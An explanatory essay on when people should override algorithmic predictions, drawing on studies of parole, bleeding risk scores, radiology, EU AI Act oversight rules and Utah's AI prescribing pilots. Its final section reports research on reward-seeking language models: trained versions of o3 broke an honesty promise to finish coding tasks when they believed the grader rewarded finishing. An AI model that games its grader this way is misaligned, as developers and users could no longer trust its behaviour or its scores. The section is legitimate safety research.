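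A study of parole in Pennsylvania, which Dawes and colleagues summarize, shows how little an interview can add. In 1977 and 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners after reading reports from prison staff and a case analyst. The parole board made final decisions about 743 of them, followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case, and granted parole to about 85 percent. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or breaking the terms of their parole. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with these failures. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules correlated at 0.22. Among released prisoners who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how likely they were to be violent correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crimes, while past heroin use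 alone correlated at 0.45.

Dawes and colleagues say nobody has produced evidence that interviewers were better at identifying the few prisoners who should stay in prison. The study couldn't have provided any, because the board didn't release those prisoners. If an interview had revealed something as decisive as a broken leg, the prisoner would probably have been among the 15 percent whom the board refused to release. The study is therefore good evidence that interviewers couldn't rank ordinary prisoners, but weaker evidence that they missed the exceptional ones.

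Dawes and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material can distract people from better evidence. An interviewer may remember a candidate's nervous answer more vividly than a fact in the file, even if the answer is a poor guide to how the candidate will behave a year later. Dawes and colleagues would still let a formula use a rating of how much the interviewer liked the candidate, because past cases would show whether that rating predicts anything.

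### Managers and sales forecasts

According to Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, most firms still let managers override software because the managers may have private information. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set the vast majority of prices, but managers monitor them and can step in, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe. Managers who know their local market may also have biases that lead them to set bad prices, a risk that *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) investigates at a pharmacy chain.

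Sales forecasting shows how a bias can reduce the value of private information. In many supply-chain companies, software forecasts demand and planners then adjust the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Planners also adjusted in the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts. Fildes and colleagues think this reflects a general bias toward optimism.

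A planner who lowers a forecast is usually reporting bad news, and so probably has a firmer reason than one who raises it in the hope that a promotion will go well. A company that finds this pattern in its own records could accept downward adjustments more readily and ask for documented reasons for upward ones.

### Testing whether experts have private information

Comparing accuracy can't show whether an expert has useful private information. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on a recorded fact X and an unrecorded fact U:

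outcome = X + U + chance

An algorithm has the exact value of X but lacks U. The expert sees both, but registers only whether each is above or below average, and is inconsistent from case to case. The algorithm's predictions can be much more accurate, but only the expert's contain information about U.

To detect such information, Alur and colleagues compare cases that look identical to the algorithm. Suppose two patients have the same nine facts on the Glasgow-Blatchford score. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and later one of them turns out to need urgent treatment. If the doctor used nothing beyond the nine facts, it was a matter of chance which patient the doctor admitted. Swapping the two decisions would then be as likely to improve them as to make them worse. The test has four steps:

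1. Pair patients who are identical, or as similar as possible, on the algorithm's inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the doctor's two decisions if it lands heads.
3. Repeat the whole set of coin tosses many times.
4. Count how often the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did.

If this almost never happens, the doctor must have used something outside the algorithm's inputs. Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence, because it checks whether the doctor's decision and the outcome are still related among patients with the same inputs.

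Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They counted a bad outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to the hospital within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome. Admitting these patients and sending the others home counted as right:

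| Rule for admitting patients | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' 55 percent makes them look worse than they were, because they accepted many unnecessary admissions to avoid sending a bleeding patient home. But admitting only patients who scored above 2 would have caught nearly as many of the bad outcomes and sent home almost twice as many of the patients who could safely leave.

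The doctors still had information that the score lacked. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have led to fewer right decisions in 42 pairs and more in 2, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had been using only the nine facts, the chance of a result at least this favorable to them would have been less than one in ten billion.

This is strong evidence that the patients doctors admitted differed from those they sent home, but there are two reasons for caution. Only admitted patients could have an urgent procedure in the hospital, which counted as a bad outcome. Some patients who recovered at home might have had one if they had been admitted. Alur and colleagues point out that they also counted patients who had to return, and that specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on these procedures. This reduces the problem but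 doesn't remove it. The test also shows only that the doctors had information beyond the nine facts. A better score might include some of that information, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

### Finding the cases where the expert helps

Knowing that doctors have private information doesn't show which patients it would help. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show where the doctors did well. When the researchers grouped patients by total score instead, the doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes for most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cutoff of 2.

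Alur and colleagues also used a broader kind of group, in which no formula of a chosen type can do much to separate the patients who will do badly from the rest. If the formulas are flowcharts with at most three questions, more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics fall into seven such groups. A hospital could check the doctors' record in each group and ask for their opinion only where it helps.

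Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proved how much an expert can add within such a group. The covariance between the expert's answers and the true outcomes measures how far the two go together. Using the expert's answers reduces the average squared error of the predictions by at least

4 × covariance²

compared with any formula of the chosen type, apart from a small allowance for how well the formulas can still separate the patients. Suppose 100 patients look alike to every formula and 50 of them are sick. The best a formula can do is to give each patient a 50 percent chance, with a squared error of 0.25. A doctor says "sick" for 40 of the sick patients and 10 of the healthy ones. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the error should fall by at least 0.09. It does, because giving an 80 percent chance to patients the doctor calls sick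 and 20 percent to the others has a squared error of 0.16.

Better probabilities don't always produce more right answers. Alur and colleagues compared eight algorithms with three radiologists who were looking for partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms gave a positive verdict for the same 148 patients, nearly 30 percent of the total, and in this group the radiologists' answers had a higher correlation with the truth. From the percentages that Alur and colleagues report, one can work out the number of right answers:

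| | Collapsed lungs identified, of 106 | Other patients correctly cleared, of 42 | Total right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Letting a radiologist override the algorithms throughout this group would therefore gain one right answer or lose nine, depending on the radiologist. The radiologists objected more often when the lung had not collapsed, so their objections do contain information. But two of them were right just over half the time when they objected, and the third about 41 percent of the time. These figures may favor the radiologists slightly, because the answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists.

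### When the machine reads the whole file

The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had, but noticed something in it that the algorithms had missed. A machine can therefore have all the recorded facts without making full use of them.

In a task from the same paper, participants judged from a photograph whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best algorithm in this part of the experiment was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best group of participants. But the participants' guesses helped predict success among photographs that the algorithm rated about the same. The algorithm used a list of 33 features, such as the number of people in the photograph and their ages, while the participants saw the whole picture. Their guesses might have added less to the predictions of a model that used the picture itself.

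Modern AI systems can take in much more than a fixed list of inputs. A language model that reads a patient's notes may find a mention of blood thinners, which the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out. The doctor's private information is then whatever isn't in the file, such as how the patient looks now, something a relative said, or a mistake in the record. This can still be a lot. Alur and colleagues note that people who have had little contact with the health system may have no record of the drugs they take. The Boston emergency-room test doesn't show how much such information helps, because the doctors and the model worked from the same written records. A doctor who had also examined the patients might have done better than the two in the test.

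It is also harder to tell whether a system that reads everything has taken a fact into account. Anyone can see that blood thinners aren't among the nine facts in the score. If they appear once in a long set of notes, the system may have taken them into account but given them little weight, or they may have had no effect on its verdict. Lange's remedy of stating the fact and asking for a new verdict is especially useful in such cases.

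A version of Alur and colleagues' test could show how much private information doctors still have. The test also works when its only input is an algorithm's prediction, so researchers wouldn't need patients with identical files. They could pair patients to whom an AI system gave the same risk after reading everything, and check whether the examining doctors' decisions fit the outcomes better than the same decisions swapped within each pair. If the real decisions fit no better, there would be little reason to let doctors override such a system on the grounds of private information.

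If the doctors' decisions did fit better, a hospital would still need to know whether their overrides were right more often than wrong. It could have doctors write down the fact behind each override before anyone knew the outcome, and then give every such patient a test to settle the diagnosis. The researchers could also enter each fact into the system and record its new diagnosis. If the system then did as well as the doctors, the hospital would need doctors to notice and report facts, but not to override the system because of them. If the doctors still did better, they would be using something they hadn't managed to put into words, or weighing the reported facts better than the system.

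## Keeping the last word with a person for reasons other than accuracy

Even a doctor with no private information can have good reason to override a more reliable system. The comparisons so far have mostly counted right answers and treated all wrong answers as equally harmful, but some errors do more harm than others. People may also want someone to be accountable for a decision, or a chance to contest it, however often the machine is right.

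### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example have a blood clot. Suppose also that the system is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, for both sick and healthy patients, and that their errors are independent. In 130 cases, the doctor suspects a clot and the system doesn't. The doctor is right in 40 of these cases and wrong in 90, so following the doctor in all of them would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 900 to 850.

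But ignoring the alarms would send 40 people home with a clot in their lungs, while acting on them would give 90 people an unnecessary scan. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, acting on them does more good than harm when

40*k* > 90, or *k* > 2.25

A missed clot is surely more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, so the doctor should order the scan. The same calculation gives a figure for each combination of opinions:

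| System's verdict | Doctor's opinion | Chance of a clot | Scan if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 97% | 0.03 |
| Clot | No clot | 69% | 0.44 |
| No clot | Clot | 31% | 2.25 |
| No clot | No clot | 3% | 36 |

If a miss is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to scan everyone whom either the doctor or the system suspects of having a clot. The error rate doesn't reflect this, because a miss and a false alarm each count as one error. The system alone makes 100 errors, 50 of them misses. Scanning whenever either one suspects a clot produces 150 errors, but only 10 are misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 550 false alarms to 240.

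The figure of 2.25 depends on how common clots are. In the earlier variation where only 150 of the 1,000 patients had one, the doctor was right in just 12 of the 165 cases where only the doctor suspected a clot. A miss would then have to be more than 12.75 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on the doctor's suspicion.

Breast cancer screening can work in a similar way. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a 2023 test by Dembrower and colleagues in which an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI worked independently, and the patient went for further tests if either suspected cancer. This saved a lot of work and caught a larger share of the cancers.

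### Building the costs into the rule

In the blog post *Judgement and Asymmetric Errors*, MacIver argues against Bishop and Trout on the grounds that some errors are worse than others. In MacIver's example, a formula selects patients who may be having a heart attack, and the hospital has room for another 20 or 30. MacIver would let a doctor fill those places from the patients the formula turned away. Everyone the formula selected still gets treated, so even a doctor with poor judgment can't increase the number of missed heart attacks and may well reduce it.

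MacIver later added a friend's objection that the hospital could use the formula to rank all the patients and give the spare places to those with the next highest scores. The doctor's choices would then be better only if they included more patients with heart attacks than the formula's next 30, which again depends on which source is more reliable.

More generally, a hospital can build the costs into the machine's decision rule. If the machine gives a probability, the hospital should act whenever

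probability of a clot > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that means scanning anyone with more than a 9 percent chance of a clot. The earlier figures for the Glasgow-Blatchford score show the same choice. A cutoff of 7 gave more right decisions than the recommended cutoff of 2, but sent home far more of the patients who went on to have bad outcomes. A hospital that wants to be cautious can therefore lower the cutoff instead of relying on its doctors to override the score.

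This reply is good when the machine gives a probability and the harms of scanning and of missing a clot are much the same for every patient. If the system says only "clot" or "no clot", the hospital has no cutoff to adjust. The doctor's opinion is then useful, although the hospital could still make it part of a rule to scan whenever either the doctor or the system suspects a clot. The harms also vary between patients. A pregnant patient may be more worried about radiation than the rule assumes, and a doctor who has talked to her can accept the system's probability and still reject its recommendation.

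### Who answers for the decision

Many people want a person to make the final decision so that someone is responsible if it goes wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write that this person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and be in control of their own actions. Sterz and colleagues think these three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, but an effective overseer must also want to reduce the risk.

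A person can be called an overseer and still fail any of these conditions. The stop button may not work, or the job may be too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that such people become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Having a doctor sign a diagnosis that the doctor can't evaluate lets the patient sue the doctor, but it doesn't make the diagnosis safer.

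A person can also be responsible for a decision without making it by their own judgment. Doctors already answer for relying on blood tests they couldn't carry out themselves. A doctor who follows a diagnostic system can likewise explain its record and why nothing about the patient seemed to call for an exception. The hospital can answer for buying the system and choosing its cutoff. The doctor must be free to override the system to be responsible in this way, but this responsibility gives no reason to override it when the doctor's own judgment is worse.

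### Whether the affected person can be heard

NarxCare, a system that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, predicts whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers might be addicted. It uses the patient's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. The patient can easily explain such a purchase, but the explanation only helps if someone who hears it can change the decision.

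An appeal meets this need without letting a person second-guess every case. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 loan applications, half of them from people who would repay, and gets 900 right. It refuses 500 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, with errors independent of the machine's, checks all the refusals. The reviewer corrects 40 mistakes but also reverses 90 correct refusals, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 850.

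Now suppose the reviewer sees only appeals, and that 30 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 45 of the 450 rightly refused. The reviewer corrects 24 mistakes and makes 9 new ones, which raises the number of correct decisions to 915. The same reviewer did harm in the earlier arrangement but improves accuracy here, because wrongly refused applicants appeal more often. They must be more than 2.25 times as likely to appeal as the others for there to be any gain, and they may not be if the people with the best cases are also the least able to argue them. Appeals also leave mistaken approvals uncorrected, because applicants don't appeal when they get the loan.

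For some decisions there is no independent record of who was right. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only another legal procedure can assess the outcome of a legal procedure. In their hiring example, a developer might treat its system as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, the ratio is only 75 percent, but this doesn't settle whether the employer has broken the law, because European courts judge discrimination more by context than by statistics. A system could meet the developer's standard every time and still have no track record on the legal question. An employer who departs from the system's list on legal grounds therefore isn't replacing a better answer to that question with a worse one, although the employer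 may get the law wrong.

### The professional's autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues defend the autonomy of professionals who use AI at work, rather than that of the patients and applicants whose cases they decide. On their account, professionals are autonomous in their field if they can make informed judgments and their own values guide those judgments. Buijsman and colleagues think AI advice can weaken both the ability to make such judgments and the role of the professionals' own values in them.

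Machines rarely give clear signs that they are failing, so users find it hard to know when to stop relying on them. Skills can also fade. Finance professionals in one study reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and how to do their tasks unaided. Values and opinions can shift without people noticing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an AI writing assistant that was biased for or against social media, and they tended to adopt the assistant's view. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30 percent when it contradicted their opinion.

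These are good reasons to worry about professionals who only ever approve a machine's output, but weaker reasons to let them overrule it, because their mistakes harm other people. In the example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who insisted on their own diagnosis in every disagreement would misdiagnose 100 more patients. Few patients would accept a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis to preserve their doctor's autonomy.

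Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind if working with AI produces better code. They don't recommend having people correct AI, which they think people do badly. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. They would rather give people independent tasks, such as the radiologist's in the breast cancer test. The radiologist stays in practice, and patients benefit from both readings.

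### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely, which would matter most if it were pursuing the wrong goals.

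Article 14 therefore protects the power to override but gives no test for when to use it, and it generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from an overseer who can step in when needed. It argues that Article 14 calls for the overseer, who may protect people better than someone who approves everything by rote.

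Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, limits decisions based "solely on automated processing". Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's highest court held that a lender's decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on the credit score, even when the lender has the formal power to decide. A lender who followed the principle against correcting a better source with a worse one, and so never departed from a more reliable score, would therefore be making automated decisions in law and would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the applicant's consent.

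Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU postponed the rules for them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

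Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act, which omits algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could read this as a choice to accept some human error to preserve human autonomy. They warn that developers might respond by designing systems that make overseers doubt correct outputs. The extra mistakes would then harm the people whose cases those outputs concern.

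### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules assume abilities people don't have. As Sterz and colleagues recount, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human involvement in automated decisions. The evidence suggested that people often miss a machine's errors and also override correct outputs. A rule requiring oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before any law relies on them to do so.

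Hindi (2025) quotes a shorter version of the argument from Green. Overseers are often short of time, and many of the systems make statistical predictions. Green says that "people are not very good at making those predictions" and asks why they would be good at evaluating the predictions.

The question is fair, but predicting and evaluating are different tasks. A person who predicts badly might still recognize a false entry in the record or know a fact that the machine lacks. Sterz and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because a hospital or government office can test whether the overseers of a particular system can do the job. The demand should apply to the machine as well, since removing the person doesn't make the decision safe if neither the person nor the machine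 has a tested record.

### Proposals to redesign oversight

Several works from 2025 and 2026 propose keeping human oversight but changing what overseers do. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with it. They say companies would ideally test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would require anything so expensive. There is still time to adopt the proposal, because only one of the Act's standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

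Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight of AI into at least three layers. A radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, while a developer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the system retrained. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, overrides that hurt more patients than they help are bad oversight, even if they show that a person is in control.

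*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes varying the person's role with the stakes. People would approve individual decisions only above a certain value or when they affect vulnerable groups, and would otherwise monitor the system or review its overall results. Overseers would train on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and overriding it would not hurt their careers. Without that protection, a formal right to override is worth little. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than the NarxCare system advises get labeled as overprescribers and risk losing their licenses or being prosecuted.

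Passi and Singh studied AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. Users need to set an agent's limits before it starts, follow its work as it goes, and be able to reconstruct it afterwards. Companies that build agents would have to provide the tools for this, and employers the time and authority. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also proposes moving away from having people approve outputs after the fact, and introducing stress tests that take account of the incentives overseers face.

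In most of these designs, people spend less time judging individual verdicts and more time deciding how the machine should work and setting its limits. This fits the evidence that people often do badly when they override a formula case by case. But setting those limits is a more demanding job, and a mistake in a cutoff affects every patient rather than the one affected by a bad override.

### When to override and when to review

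A person can be justified in overriding a machine without believing that they predict better than it does. The override is justified if acting on the machine's recommendation would be wrong even if its prediction were as reliable as its record suggests. A doctor should order the scan if a 31 percent chance of a clot is too dangerous to ignore and the system's cutoff doesn't reflect that. If a competent patient refuses an operation, the surgeon shouldn't perform it, even if the system's prediction of success is almost certainly right. An employer should reject a shortlist that would break discrimination law, even if the system predicts job performance very well.

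Wanting someone to be responsible for a decision, or wanting it explained, doesn't justify changing the verdict. A bank can name a person who answers for its lending system, tell a refused applicant which facts counted against them, and offer an appeal. If the applicant shows that one of those facts is false, the bank can correct it and run the system again. Professionals who want to keep their skills can work through cases on their own without replacing the machine's verdict whenever they disagree.

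A refused borrower can usually wait a few weeks for an appeal, but a patient in severe pain whom NarxCare has wrongly flagged needs help sooner. The doctor could prescribe enough for a few days while someone checks the record. Even for this short override, the doctor has to weigh the patient's pain against the serious harm the drug could do if the system was right.

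## How far can a machine's track record be trusted?

The principle applies only if someone knows the machine is more reliable than the person on the cases at hand. *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments* quotes Robyn Dawes's 2002 advice to professionals, which includes this condition. They should leave a prediction entirely to a formula if it is "well-validated", beats professional judgment and exists "in a relevant decision making context". A hospital can easily check this for a formula it tested on its own patients last year. Checking is harder when the patients are different, the formula is old, or the machine may have learned to score well without learning to do the job.

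### The Canadian risk score in India

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) predicts whether a violent offender will commit another violent crime. It adds up twelve weighted facts, including the offender's age at the time of the crime, trouble at elementary school and separation from a parent before the age of 16. Its developers worked mainly with violent psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution. Bishop and Trout report that it also works for offenders who aren't psychiatric patients and for criminals in the United States, but in 2005 they knew of no test in India. They ask what someone should do if they have to predict violence among Indian offenders and have no time to test the guide there.

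Bishop and Trout argue that the score's performance in India should be compared with that of unaided judgment in India. The score may well do worse there than in Canada. Many people would then fall back on their own judgment because it seems more adaptable, but that may do worse in India too. Doubt about the score is not evidence that it will do worse than the person. Perhaps neither will beat chance, but Bishop and Trout would still bet on the method that did better in similar places.

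Conditions in India give their reply some support. According to SPRF's *The Use of Psychological Risk Assessment Tools in Sentencing* (2025), Indian sentencing and parole decisions still rely on clinical diagnoses from manuals that were not designed to predict risk. The national prison manual recommends a psychological evaluation before parole but sets no reliability standard for it. SPRF also mentions the criticism that one of these manuals, the DSM-5, takes too little account of India's cultural diversity. VRAG would share this weakness, because two of its twelve facts are diagnoses based on DSM criteria, but so would a clinician who relied on the same manual.

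It is uncertain how widely the score applies, even within Canada. In 2015 a Canadian court strongly cautioned against further use of five risk tools, including VRAG and a psychopathy checklist that supplies one of its inputs, according to Palo Alto University. An Indigenous prisoner had brought the case, and in 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had not done enough to check that the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The ruling is a good reason to test the tools, but it doesn't show that clinicians would predict better without them.

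A short calculation shows how much doubt about a machine it takes to favor the person. Suppose that at home the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. In a new place, the machine either works as well as before, with probability *t*, or does no better than a coin. Its expected reliability there is

0.9*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*)

If the person is still right 80 percent of the time, the machine is more likely to be right only when *t* is above 75 percent. If the person's reliability falls to 65 percent in the new place, *t* needs to be above only 37.5 percent. Someone who discounts the machine's record but not their own will therefore go back to human judgment too soon.

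### When the person has the better claim

The reply works less well when there is some evidence about how the machine gets its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a pneumonia-detection system. The system had learned to recognize the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than signs of the disease.

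An invented example shows how such a system could earn an excellent record. Two hospitals each supply 500 X-rays. At the first, 450 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 50 do. A system that recognizes only the hospital can get 900 of the 1,000 right by calling every X-ray from the first positive and every X-ray from the second negative. A radiologist who gets 800 right looks like the worse source. At a third hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia. The system can't tell which ones, so it is right only about half the time there, but the radiologist may still be right about 80 percent of the time because she looks at the lungs.

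Bishop and Trout's bet depends on the new place resembling the old ones in whatever made the machine succeed. Here it doesn't, and anyone who knew what the system had learned could predict the failure. The problem is visible in each hospital's results, though not in the overall score, because the system gives every patient at a hospital the same answer. It would also show up in a test at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. VRAG's success with American offenders is better evidence because it comes from a test of this kind, and Bishop and Trout themselves call a rule suspect if nobody has tried it on a wide range of groups.

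When the stakes are high, they would first test the rule against experts on the new cases. The test needn't be large. In 100 cases, the machine and the person from the earlier example of 1,000 cases would disagree about 26 times, and the machine would be right in about 18 of those. If the two were equally reliable, the machine would be right in 18 or more of the 26 only about 4 percent of the time. It takes years to find out whether a prediction of violence was right, but a prison service could apply the score to the old files of prisoners whose later history it knows.

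A rule can also go out of date in a setting where it once worked. Bishop and Trout say this can happen when policing, housing subsidies or emergency health care change, or when people know that a formula is judging them. They think updating a rule with recent outcomes often matters more than working out when to override it.

Fresh outcomes can be hard to get when the rule's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A bank can't tell from its records whether its loan cutoff has become too strict, because the applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff and accepting any losses as the cost of the information.

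### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying to build a record for medical AI in stages. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported, the state approved a system from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

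1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. It covers only adults and only treatments for the skin, and it excludes severe acne. The system can only choose from a list of approved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured clinical data.

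This design has a big advantage over importing a record from elsewhere, because the system earns its independence on the kind of patient it will go on treating. But 100 patients can't reveal rare errors. If a system makes a serious error in a share *e* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a perfect run leaves reasonably plausible:

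| Patients treated without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% |

An error rate of 3 percent may be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a heart drug. The stages make sense largely because the possible harm is small, and a riskier drug would need far more supervised cases. It would also help to set in advance the error rate the system has to beat before moving to the next stage.

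Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If each case has one right answer and the clinicians chose theirs independently, the two sources' accuracy differs by less than four percentage points, because they disagreed in fewer than 4 percent of cases. The figure therefore suggests that the system is about as good as the clinicians, but can't show that it is better. If the clinicians saw the recommendation first, the figure may not show even that much, since they may have approved treatments they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

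An earlier pilot in Utah shows how people can dispute such a record. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In April the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the program, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Hooper Lundy also notes that the incidents reported so far posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. But this assessment uses the supervising clinicians' decisions as the standard, so it would miss any mistake that the system and the clinicians both made.

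Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in staged pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is weak on its own, because reviewing every case forever would be pointless if the reviewers rarely improved anything. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, raises a better one in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She calls most of the 190 drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warns that approval for one use soon leads to much wider use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, but within months the state let Nolla's system write them. Wider use does no harm if each new use has to establish its own record. A good record in renewing diabetes drugs is little evidence that a system can choose a first treatment well, and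 a good record with one version of a system is weaker evidence about the next version.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A classifier that relies on recognizing the hospital fails when the hospital changes. Similar failures could be harder to detect in some AI systems, because they can recognize a test and do what it rewards. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. After training, a model may do what its developers intended, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call the second disposition reward-seeking.

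As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two dispositions produce the same behavior. If either kind of model would get 900 of 1,000 test questions right, a score of 900 doesn't change the odds that a model is one kind rather than the other, and adding more questions of the same sort won't help.

Højmark and colleagues therefore looked for a situation in which the two kinds of model would behave differently. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a large set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would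 reward that.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The versions broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
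|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when the company's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. The researchers also ran 14 sets of coding tasks with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. This makes it more likely that training had increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than just helping the model absorb the documents better.

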